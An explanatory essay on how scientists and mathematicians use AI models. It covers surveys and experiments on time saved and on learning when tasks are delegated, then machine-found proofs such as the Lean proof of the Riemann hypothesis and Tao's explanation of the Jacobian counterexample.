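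Results that go beyond such calculations can be hard to judge at all. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that researchers have used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new proposal for quantum gravity that no experiment or computer check can currently test. A person can guide such a project for weeks and still not know whether the guidance helped. The number of preprints in theoretical high-energy physics rose by about 30% in the first ten months of 2026, so physicists have more proposals to assess.

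At a debate covered by Physics World, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, argued that asking good questions is still entirely a human task. He thinks models give the consensus answer, while the best physicists depart from it. Raju's test is consistent with his claim about questions, since people wrote them all. Unutmaz's case fits that claim less well, because GPT-5 Pro proposed a mechanism that specialists had missed and several experiments they had not planned. People still have to carry out those experiments, and the mechanism could be wrong.

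Models have more trouble when the evidence is incomplete, as with the hidden glued joint in Weston and colleagues' simulated plate. Real equipment often has faults that nobody has mentioned. Climate science has a related difficulty because researchers have to weigh many conflicting studies. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes a climate report that scientists wrote with an AI assistant. The scientists supplied most of the final text and references. They found that the assistant struggled to combine numerical ranges from different sources and sometimes left things out. None of them fully trusted it, and 31% did not trust it at all. The same share thought its first draft had anchored their reasoning, while 23% disagreed.

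### What scientists say they save

Surveys cover far more researchers than these cases do, but in much less detail. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom with 15 million interactions with Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

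Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, adds that nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards physical experiments and validation. Gamble calls this a gap between what people can predict and what they can validate. The gap makes human decisions about what to test more important. If a model suggests two hundred ideas and a laboratory can test ten a year, someone has to choose the ten. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, so these choices may be becoming more cautious.

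None of this measures guidance, because the average would be the same whether scientists saved seven hours by giving a model a spreadsheet and accepting the result or by arguing with it at length about a mechanism. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of 207,049 research sessions found scientists using Claude most where it already performs well, not on the problems they consider hardest. Much of the time saved may therefore come from work that needs little guidance.

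People are also poor at estimating how long something would have taken without help. Everyone who worked on the climate report said AI had made them at least twice as fast, but 54% put the factor at two to three and 31% put it above ten. Some may have had easier tasks, but they were all working on the same project. Spears thought his six hours had replaced six person-months of work, which he called a factor of about 1,000. Six person-months is roughly 1,000 working hours, so even if he estimated the work correctly, the factor is closer to 160.

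Expectations are even weaker evidence. In an OpenAI survey of 250 scientists, 97.6% expected AI to bring forward an important discovery in their field. They were answering a hypothetical question about a discovery that would otherwise take ten years, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), so their answers don't show that any discovery has come sooner.

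Records of conversations provide more information about what people do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the model what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction, but when working on a specific question they typically supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. On average, they followed up on about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when a request needed more expertise.

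That pattern suggests that scientists intervene where their knowledge is most useful. But asking for a clearer explanation is not strictly guidance, and when a scientist doesn't follow up, the answer may have been right, the scientist may have given up, or the answer may have been checked in a laboratory. Two of the three people who wrote the study work at OpenAI and the third is a paid contractor there, so outside researchers should repeat it.

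### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI estimates in its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, while the agents failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

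These figures are more useful than a survey average because they separate tasks that needed help from tasks that didn't. But they cover work that OpenAI's researchers chose to hand over and described in their own words. As the agents improve, researchers will probably give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. If researchers instead learn to avoid tasks the agents fail at, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. OpenAI also estimated how long each task would take a person, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

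"Unaided" refers only to what happens after the request. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) stated that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. An agent may watch a training run for three hours without help, but someone has already decided that the run is worth doing and what would count as a problem.

Humans are more involved in longer tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in the September figures, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours required at least one intervention. This is the closest the published figures come to measuring the value of guidance, but an intervention could be a new idea, a code correction or permission to continue. Some of the agents might also have recovered without help. OpenAI could test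 this more easily than most laboratories, because it could withhold help on a random sample of tasks and compare the results.

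## How the way of using a model affects what the user learns

OpenAI's success rates measure how many tasks were finished, not whether the user learned anything. Learning matters in research because people often need what they learned on one problem to solve the next. A user can delegate a problem, asking the model for the finished answer without working on it, or use the model actively, working alongside it by proposing ideas, questioning its steps and asking for explanations. Many people suspect that those who delegate understand less afterwards. Several experiments are relevant to this, but they studied pupils, students and programmers, not mathematicians.

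### Why working on a problem might teach more

An exercise from one of these experiments illustrates the reasoning. A pupil has to find the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A likely mistake is to take 2, the number in front of x, as the slope, which gives y = 2x + 7. But a pupil who draws both lines will see that they cross at (−4, −1), so they can't be parallel.

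The failed attempt shows that something is wrong with the slope. The pupil has to rewrite the original equation as y = (2/3)x + 5/3 to find that the slope is 2/3. Working out why this matters may also reveal a shortcut. Any line parallel to the original has the form 2x − 3y + c = 0, and substituting the point gives c = 13. A pupil who asks a chatbot for the answer gets 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 immediately. But this pupil never makes the mistake, has no reason to explain anything, and will probably misread the slope in the next exercise.

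Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the research, warns against students using AI to bypass the struggle through which they acquire a skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) contrast current AI systems with a mentor, who cares more about a person's growth than about immediate results. Someone used to instant answers may give up sooner on a problem that doesn't have one.

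However, some struggles teach nothing useful. A programmer can spend an hour looking for a missing bracket, and a model that finds it leaves more time for the interesting part of the work. So the effect on learning should depend on which part of the work the person hands to the model.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They randomly gave half of them an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Both groups could search the web. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, one of which was a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

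The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. Shen and Tamkin report this difference as 17%, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. If the assistant had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But it did help people finish, as everyone who had it completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

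The errors participants ran into may explain much of the gap in scores, which was largest on the questions about finding errors. The median participant ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. Some of these errors taught people how Trio works. For example, Trio sometimes needs to be given a function f to run later. A beginner may write f() instead, which passes on the result of calling the function, and the program stops with an error. Correcting this requires understanding the difference between f and f(), and the quiz tested such concepts. If the assistant writes f correctly the first time, the programmer may never notice that difference.

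Some struggle was less useful. In an earlier pilot, people without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study. In two other pilots, at least a quarter of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, in one case despite an explicit warning.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

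| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
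| Repeatedly had the assistant check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, and the 12 in the last three about 33%. Together they averaged 51%, so the group without AI must have averaged roughly two thirds. The active users therefore seem to have learned about as much as people who had no assistant.

This comparison is much weaker than the one between the two halves of the study, because participants chose how to use the assistant. The seven who asked only about concepts may have been more curious or more capable from the start. The people who kept asking for fixes were the slowest and scored lowest, but they may already have been lost and so had more to fix. In groups this small, one unusual person can also change the average considerably.

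Participants also had little reason to learn, because Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee of $150. Some who had the assistant said afterwards that they had been lazy or wished they had given Trio more attention. A researcher who expects to need the material next month would probably use the assistant differently.

### School mathematics with two chatbots

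Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, came closer to controlling how people used a model. In autumn 2023 they worked with nearly a thousand pupils in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

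The classes differed only in the help available during practice. Some had their notes and textbooks, and others had one of two chatbots built on GPT-4. The plain chatbot was instructed only to help with the problem. The tutoring chatbot was instructed to ask for the pupil's own work first, give small hints and never reveal the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct answer and likely mistakes. For the exercise on parallel lines, it was supposed to start by asking what the pupil knew about the lines' slopes.

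With the control group's average as the baseline, the estimated scores out of 100 were:

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutoring chatbot | 65 | 32 |

Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in the exam. Shen and Tamkin also reported a 17% loss, but they calculated it differently. The pupils lost 17% of a low score, or about 5 points out of 100, whereas the programmers in their study lost at least 15 points. In standard deviations, the pupils' loss was about a quarter of the programmers'.

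Two results suggest that the pupils were copying from the plain chatbot, and their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" First, the chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that its mistakes in reasoning lowered scores on the matching exam problems. They should have lowered those scores if the chatbot had harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods. Second, its arithmetic slips harmed pupils' practice scores about as much as its mistakes in reasoning, although pupils should find arithmetic easier to check.

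The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so pupils' existing inclination to copy cannot explain the difference in results. The experiment is therefore better evidence against delegation than the table of programmers. The tutoring chatbot also had the correct solutions, which gave it an advantage, but the analysis of errors suggests that withholding the answer mattered more.

Even so, pupils who used the tutoring chatbot did only about as well in the exam as pupils who used notes and a textbook, although it more than doubled their practice scores. They believed they had done significantly better in the exam, and pupils who used the plain chatbot did not notice that they had done worse.

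### When access to a model helped

A more recent trial had a different result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use AI. All students then took a test without help, and another a week later.

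Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. They were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Their essays were hardly better at first, but the ones they wrote without AI a week later were clearer and more relevant to the question. Only 68% of the students allowed to use AI did so. If permission made no difference to those who didn't use it, the users gained about 10 points on the first test.

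These effects are modest, and the tests were short. The first test had five multiple-choice questions, so a gain of 6.7 points is about a third of a question. AI access also led to more rule-breaking during that test, though Contractor and Reyes think this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

The students had more reason to learn than the programmers, because they knew that they would be tested and that their results would affect their pay. They also delegated different work. Students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. The programmers encountered the ideas in their quiz by writing code, whereas the students could learn how carbon capture works mainly by reading about it. The students may therefore have lost little by delegating part of the essay, and gained time for reading. This seems the most likely explanation for the different results,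 although the two trials also differed in subject, participants and test.

How students used AI also seemed to matter. About half of the users mainly had it explain concepts, and their test gains lasted the week. About a third mainly had it write for them, and their essays were no longer better when they had to write without it. Students again chose their own approach, and those with better grades and admission-test scores tended to gain more from access, so ability may explain part of the difference.

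*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports a less favourable result from a different comparison. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, people learned about a topic either from a model's summary or through an ordinary web search. Those who read the summary reported shallower knowledge, even when the main facts were the same. Melumad and Yun attribute this to summary readers not having to find sources and put the information together themselves.

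The participants' own impressions may be wrong, as the Turkish pupils' were, but the advice they wrote is stronger evidence. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who did not know how the writers had learned about the topic, found advice based on model summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy. Adding live web links to the summary did not solve the problem. In Gizmodo, Melumad says that people who already had a summary weren't motivated to dig deeper.

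These results are compatible with Contractor and Reyes's because Melumad and Yun tested AI as a substitute for searching, while Contractor and Reyes's students could use it alongside everything else they had, including an introductory text. A mathematician who asks a model which papers to read and then reads them is more like those students, while one who reads only the model's summary takes the risk that Melumad and Yun describe.

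### The comparison with calculators

Teachers faced a similar question with calculators, and *The calculator analogy* concludes from that history that much depends on how people teach with a tool and in what circumstances. It also describes four meta-analyses from 2025, which combine the results of many studies and on average link language models to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge. One found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy. There are no long-term studies yet, and Contractor and Reyes point out that many studies test systems adapted for teaching, not the chatbots that students ordinarily use.

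Bastani and colleagues see two important differences between ChatGPT and a calculator. ChatGPT can do a much wider range of intellectual work, and it is often wrong. Language models make considerably fewer errors now than when GPT-4 failed half of their school problems. Users therefore get more correct answers, but they also have less reason to check them, and they may learn less as a result.

Someone with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, which requires some understanding of the problem, whereas someone with a language model can increasingly delegate that decision too. Scherrer used GPT-5 Pro much as he might have used a calculator. He gave it an integral after working out why the integral mattered and what the answer should look like. Price's use was hardly comparable, because he pasted in an Erdős problem without knowing its history and left the decisions as well as the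 calculations to the model.

### From learners to experts

More than half of the programmers had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary of the study describes them as mostly junior. Average scores were higher without AI at every level of experience, but only four people had less than four years. Programmers with general experience therefore still seemed to learn less about something new when they used AI. Mathematicians are in the same position when a model takes them outside their field, as when Claude led Alpöge deep into automorphic forms.

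An expert who delegates a type of calculation they have done a hundred times misses little chance to learn, and the main danger is getting out of practice. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. It found patterns consistent with a loss of skill after the doctors had routinely worked with AI. Contractor and Reyes also cite evidence that AI helped customer-support agents learn. Neither job is much like proving theorems, but the endoscopists, like the expert delegating a familiar calculation, were specialists doing their usual work.

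Experts also spend much longer on a problem than anyone did in these trials. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses field data to look for changes in how people practise elite skills. It found that newer groups practise differently, in a way consistent with AI use, and that differences in skill do not explain this. But the data do not show that AI caused the change. For causal evidence, the study relies partly on Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which lasted about an hour.

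Gowers delegated the sumset problem to ChatGPT and still misjudged why it was hard after the model had written two preprints on it, though he was testing the model, not trying to master the subject. Conitzer also delegated a problem to ChatGPT, and he found his own proof after learning the answer from ChatGPT's proof.

Conitzer's approach resembles that of the two programmers with the highest scores in the table, who got code from the assistant first and then asked questions about it. Three cases do not prove much, but they suggest that someone can start with a complete answer and still understand it. The person's next steps probably matter more than whether they started that way.

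### What researchers say about their own understanding

Idrissi uses models to explain unfamiliar mathematics and is happy for one to supply the key idea of a proof, but he wants to know why the result is true. He writes that if a model answered a question about configuration spaces that had bothered him for years, he would be interested but would not consider the work done until he understood the reason. He also thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even when the proof explains little.

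He also finds models poor at writing mathematics. They may spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the main point in a turn of phrase. An extra assumption can slip into an otherwise sensible argument, and finding it takes expertise, so researchers have a practical reason to keep their understanding up to date. In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who used AI fell furthest behind at finding errors, the skill a person most needs when checking a model's work.

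*Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) describes how the time needed to understand things limits the speed of research. The blogger estimates a productivity gain of around 50%, even though models can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Both can be true if models help with only some of the work. A 50% gain means the same work takes two thirds of the time, so if models did their part instantly, that part would previously have taken a third of the total.

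Dynomight thinks doing mathematics has to include understanding it, which limits how fast a person can go however good the models become. For example, if understanding took a fifth of the original time and nothing could shorten it, the whole project could go at most five times as fast. Dynomight still thinks research could become much faster with a person involved. Better explanations could raise the limit by making understanding quicker.

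Michael Freedman, a Fields medallist now at Harvard, thinks that models have already made mathematicians study harder than they have since school. In *Mathematicians* (Freedman, 2026), he argues that models are competent in every field, so people have to learn more to keep up. He advises researchers to learn everything they can from a model about a problem and its context, and to push it until it gets stuck. He hopes this will give them the feeling, rare in research, of having all the relevant information and needing only an idea of their own.

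This is active use, and it draws on the model's knowledge before the person has committed to an approach. But Freedman adds that if the model solves the problem outright, the problem was not hard enough. He published this in mid-November and named the Riemann hypothesis as one of the problems people should think about. The proof by Alpöge and Claude appeared within a week. His advice about learning may still be good, but researchers who follow it could find it increasingly hard to choose a problem on which the model gets stuck.

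All these accounts depend on people judging their own progress. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt says people are probably misreporting how much models help them. He asks whether someone who can now find lemma 3.7 more quickly is doing research faster if the difficult part is having a good idea. The same doubt applies to learning, because a clear explanation can leave a reader feeling well informed but unable to use it.

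Self-assessments can be accurate, however. The Turkish pupils overestimated how much their chatbots had helped them, but the estimates of Contractor and Reyes's students were close to the truth after they had used AI themselves. Mathematicians may also have an advantage, since they can test their understanding by proving a variation on the result or explaining it to a sceptical colleague. Idrissi has to be able to explain an argument before he puts his name to it, which is a more demanding test than asking himself whether he has learned something.

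Some mathematicians do mathematics mainly to understand it. In *Fast math/slow math*, Antieau (2026) compares this attitude to the slow food movement. One of his favourite activities is reading a single paper over several months, and a model that summarised the paper in a minute would shorten an activity he wants to spend time on.

Younger people may find it harder to keep that attitude. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu remembers the joy of struggling with hard problems together at summer camps. She writes that many of her friends from mathematics, now in their early twenties, feel disheartened and torn about continuing. If they lose interest, they will learn less however well they use a model. The experiments are somewhat reassuring. Contractor and Reyes's students enjoyed learning 13% more when they could use AI, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers reported high enjoyment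 with or without it. But participants were rating a single session, which may say little about whether people like Panidapu's friends will stay in mathematics.

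## Proofs that are correct but not understood

A person who delegates a problem and learns little from the answer can usually find someone else who understands the answer. But in November 2026 nobody could fully explain the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Knowing that it is true is already useful, because many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized version now hold without that assumption. One example is Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers. In its later form, the test classifies an odd number n as prime if n passes a quick check with every whole number from 2 up to 2(ln n)². The generalized hypothesis guarantees that a number that isn't prime will fail at least one check. A 300-digit number needs fewer than a million checks. A programmer can rely on this guarantee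 without knowing anything about theta lifts, although the practical gain is small because other reliable tests already exist.

### What Thurston thought mathematicians produce

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston argues that mathematicians mainly produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of it. His example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with an enormous computer calculation, and their proof caused a long controversy. Thurston suggests that few critics doubted the result, but that they also wanted to understand it. He compares their reaction to that of someone new to computers who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the list isn't what they wanted.

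Thurston used "understanding" to mean more than following each step of a proof. He lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent, a speed, and the view of its graph under an ever stronger microscope. All of them fit the same formal definition, but someone who knows only that definition may miss what the others suggest.

Thurston's early career shows what can happen when a mathematician proves theorems faster than he explains them. He proved a series of dramatic results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a conventional style that assumed a great deal of background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another not to enter the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", though he believed that plenty of good questions remained. In his next subject, three-dimensional spaces,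 he put most of his effort into explaining how he thought and sent notes to about 1,200 people, and that field flourished. Two fields are not much evidence, but a company that releases hundreds of difficult proofs at once could well discourage people in the same way.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget that he wrote it to defend himself against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained that he never fully published the proof of one of his major theorems. Their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, warns that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience to what others need. Thurston's critics thought he had the understanding but had not written down enough of the proof, whereas in the Riemann hypothesis example the proof is complete but the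 understanding is missing. Thurston would not have wanted to give up either proof or understanding, since he says he is not asking for weaker standards of proof.

### Tao's five stages

Tao quotes Thurston's essay in his own and works out what its view of mathematics would require in practice. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. Pursuing only this goal would produce many wrong solutions, so the solutions need checking. But a checked proof may still be impossible to follow, so somebody has to explain it. Other mathematicians then have to accept the result and use it, which journals support through editors and referees. Finally, the result enters the textbooks in its most natural form, often with a better proof than the original. This gives five stages: generating, verifying, explaining, publishing and absorbing into the standard theory. Tao considers the last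 the slowest and most valuable.

When proofs were hard to find, progress in finding, checking or explaining them usually meant progress in the other two, so counting theorems was a reasonable way to judge how a subject was doing. Tao expects models to generate proofs much faster than people can deal with them, and calls the result "proof indigestion". In First Proof's second batch, one day's work by four AI systems kept 30 expert referees busy. Lean can take over much of the checking, but the proofs then have to wait for someone to explain them. Tao acknowledges that referees were overworked, and the literature was growing too fast, before models started producing proofs.

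Better writing by models would help, but Tao thinks a proof can be too polished. In a proof written by a person, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark often shows where the author struggled, and therefore where the reader should slow down. A model may make routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in his own frustrated notes. Working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out. However, this kind of difficulty teaches only the readers who get through it. Thurston thinks his own difficult papers on foliations drove students away.

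Tao also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, and that mathematicians should regard a proof nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has checked it.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann proof was incomplete by Tao's rule when it appeared. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code in about 175,000 files, only one of which contains comments, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, calculates that one person working full-time would need more than 13 years to read it all. Alpöge also had a written version of about 60,000 pages, but thought it inappropriate to publish such "slop". Lean code without comments is an extreme case of what Tao describes, because a decisive inequality in it looks much like a routine calculation.

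The code's size was partly avoidable. Volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it. The rest developed the tools for that argument, including a lot of established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. The volunteers tried deleting everything the theorem didn't use, but this removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

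Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published *grh-lean*, a complete rewrite they had made with Claude. Its compact version has about 76,000 lines. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer that already has Mathlib. At Cutts's reading speed, someone could read the compact version in about 16 working days.

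A shorter proof is not necessarily clearer. Sernau's group also released a version for human readers, with documentation and a guide, that has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact version. Using the 250,000-page figure, Jay estimates that the compact code corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310. Both estimates are rough because compact code fits more mathematics into each line.

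Explanations began to appear within days. Rubinstein followed his 265-page guide to the original with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. McBurnett reports that Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which lists the steps still taken on trust. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) looks forward to learning more "as we collectively come to understand it". Torres notes that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

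### A paper its author called slop

Buckmaster and Alpöge tried to make their Euler proof readable before they published it. Buckmaster called the first model-written proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read". They verified it in Lean on 22 August and then worked around the clock to understand it and turn it into a proper paper.

When they released the results in early September, Buckmaster still thought the Euler paper could "only be described as AI slop", and he apologised for it. He would have preferred to spend several more weeks on the writing, but says outside pressure forced them to publish. By then rumours about their work were circulating and the dispute with OpenAI had begun.

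Few people could have been better prepared to read this proof, since both men had worked on the problem for most of a year, but about two weeks of intense effort was not enough. The Lean check was finished one week after the result. Tao's imbalance can therefore arise even when two specialists badly want to explain a single theorem.

### Whether a proof has to give insight

Some people would go further than Tao and say that an unreadable proof isn't really a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede start from the idea that proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, they can go through the argument themselves, but only if it is intelligible and one person can pass its ideas on to another. For most of history this requirement added little, since nobody could prove a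 theorem without grasping the main ideas behind it.

Ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, so philosophers have had to explain why these proofs are so convincing. The usual answer is that mathematicians could turn them into complete formal proofs. On this view, the formal proof is the ideal and the readable one approximates it. De Toffoli and Duede think that the influx of machine-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal, one that includes insight. Jordan Ellenberg took a similar position a year before Alpöge's announcement. Cutts quotes Ellenberg as saying "I just don't care that that exists" about a hypothetical huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

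Cutts replies that anyone who trusts Lean to check proofs has to accept this one. The compact version strengthens her case, because a person with a good computer can now check the proof in an afternoon without having to trust Anthropic. They still have to trust the checking software, but mathematicians routinely rely on trust. As a student, Thurston was surprised to learn that people cited theorems without reading the proofs, and that some accepted results had no written source at all. De Toffoli and Duede also accept that mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own fields.

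But De Toffoli and Duede are right that a person who runs the checker doesn't learn why the theorem holds. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "proof", since both sides can agree that the hypothesis is true and that people don't yet understand why. Tao's word, "incomplete", seems the best description because it lets people rely on the theorem while making clear that work remains.

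Another reply is that first proofs by people are often obscure too. Seminar groups told Thurston they had spent three weeks working out the details of one section of his notes. People's proofs can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

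An obscure human proof usually comes with an author who can answer questions. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while specialists in analysis needed an hour for the same parts. Alpöge cannot yet explain the hardest part of the Riemann proof. People can ask Claude about it, but a fluent answer may be wrong. Tao also complains that people can learn little about how models solve problems. This is partly due to company policy, but Anthropic did publish a record of how Claude found its result on two thirds of the zeta zeros, including some of its false starts.

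People may also be able to build on a proof before they understand it. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the Riemann method to whole families of number systems, though its result depends on three published theorems that Axiom has not formalized. Thurston valued breakthroughs partly because a new way of thinking can usually be applied to other problems. Axiom's work suggests that some of this wider application is possible while the original argument is still largely unexplained, but it is not clear how much of the method Axiom's researchers understood.

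### How the Jacobian counterexample came to make sense

The Jacobian conjecture shows how people can come to understand a machine-found result afterwards. It concerns maps F that use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n complex numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how F stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, F never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that F then sends no two points to the same place, however far apart they are, so that another polynomial map can reverse it.

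Alpöge announced a counterexample for n = 3 on 20 July 2026, which he had found with Claude:

F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

The Jacobian determinant of F is −2 everywhere, but F sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can verify this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed it that day with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

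None of this explained where the formula came from. A map made of polynomials of degree seven has only 360 coefficients to adjust, but its determinant could have degree 18, so 1,329 of the determinant's coefficients would have to vanish for it to be constant. A day later, Tao published an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. (His post gives 1,299 instead of 1,329, apparently a slip.) Others had already explained the example geometrically, but Tao wanted a version that used little algebraic geometry and as few "miracles" as possible.

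He starts by multiplying two simple polynomials,

L = as + bt and Q = cs² + dst + et².

The product LQ is a cubic with coefficients ac, ad + bc, ae + bd and be. Most cubics are products of three different linear factors, and any of the three can be L, with the product of the other two as Q. Three different pairs (L, Q) therefore give the same cubic, which is why three points in the counterexample have the same image.

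Doubling L and halving Q also leaves the product unchanged. To remove this ambiguity, Tao requires that

a²e − abd + b²c = 1.

The left-hand side is the resultant, which is zero exactly when L and Q share a root. Here it is 1, so they never do. If L and Q change slightly, the roots of the cubic move only slightly, and it is still clear which one belongs to L. So two neighbouring pairs never have the same product, even though three pairs far apart can.

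The next step is to get down to three dimensions. Tao fixes one coefficient of the cubic by requiring ad + bc = 1, which leaves three coefficients as the output. The input now consists of five numbers that satisfy two equations. This gives a three-dimensional space, but for a counterexample it has to be ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise. When a isn't zero, the equations give

d = (1 − bc)/a and e = (1 + abd − b²c)/a²,

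so a, b and c determine everything. When a is zero, the equations become bc = 1 and b²c = 1. These force b and c to equal 1 and leave d and e free.

Dividing by a could cause trouble as a approaches zero. Tao avoids this by writing b = 1 + au and c = 1 − (3/2)au + a²v, which makes the divisions exact. For example, d becomes the polynomial u/2 − av + (3/2)au² − a²uv. The numbers a, u and v then describe the whole space using only polynomials, as the counterexample requires.

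Converting the three colliding points into these terms shows what they are. They correspond to the three ways of splitting a single cubic,

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2),

with a different factor as L each time. The formula no longer looks like 1,329 lucky cancellations, because it comes from multiplying polynomials.

Apart from symmetries, there are three kinds of condition that Tao could have used to cut the dimension down to three, and only one gives ordinary space. He can verify this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. His readers at least know exactly which step is still surprising, and he fears polished writing will hide this sort of information.

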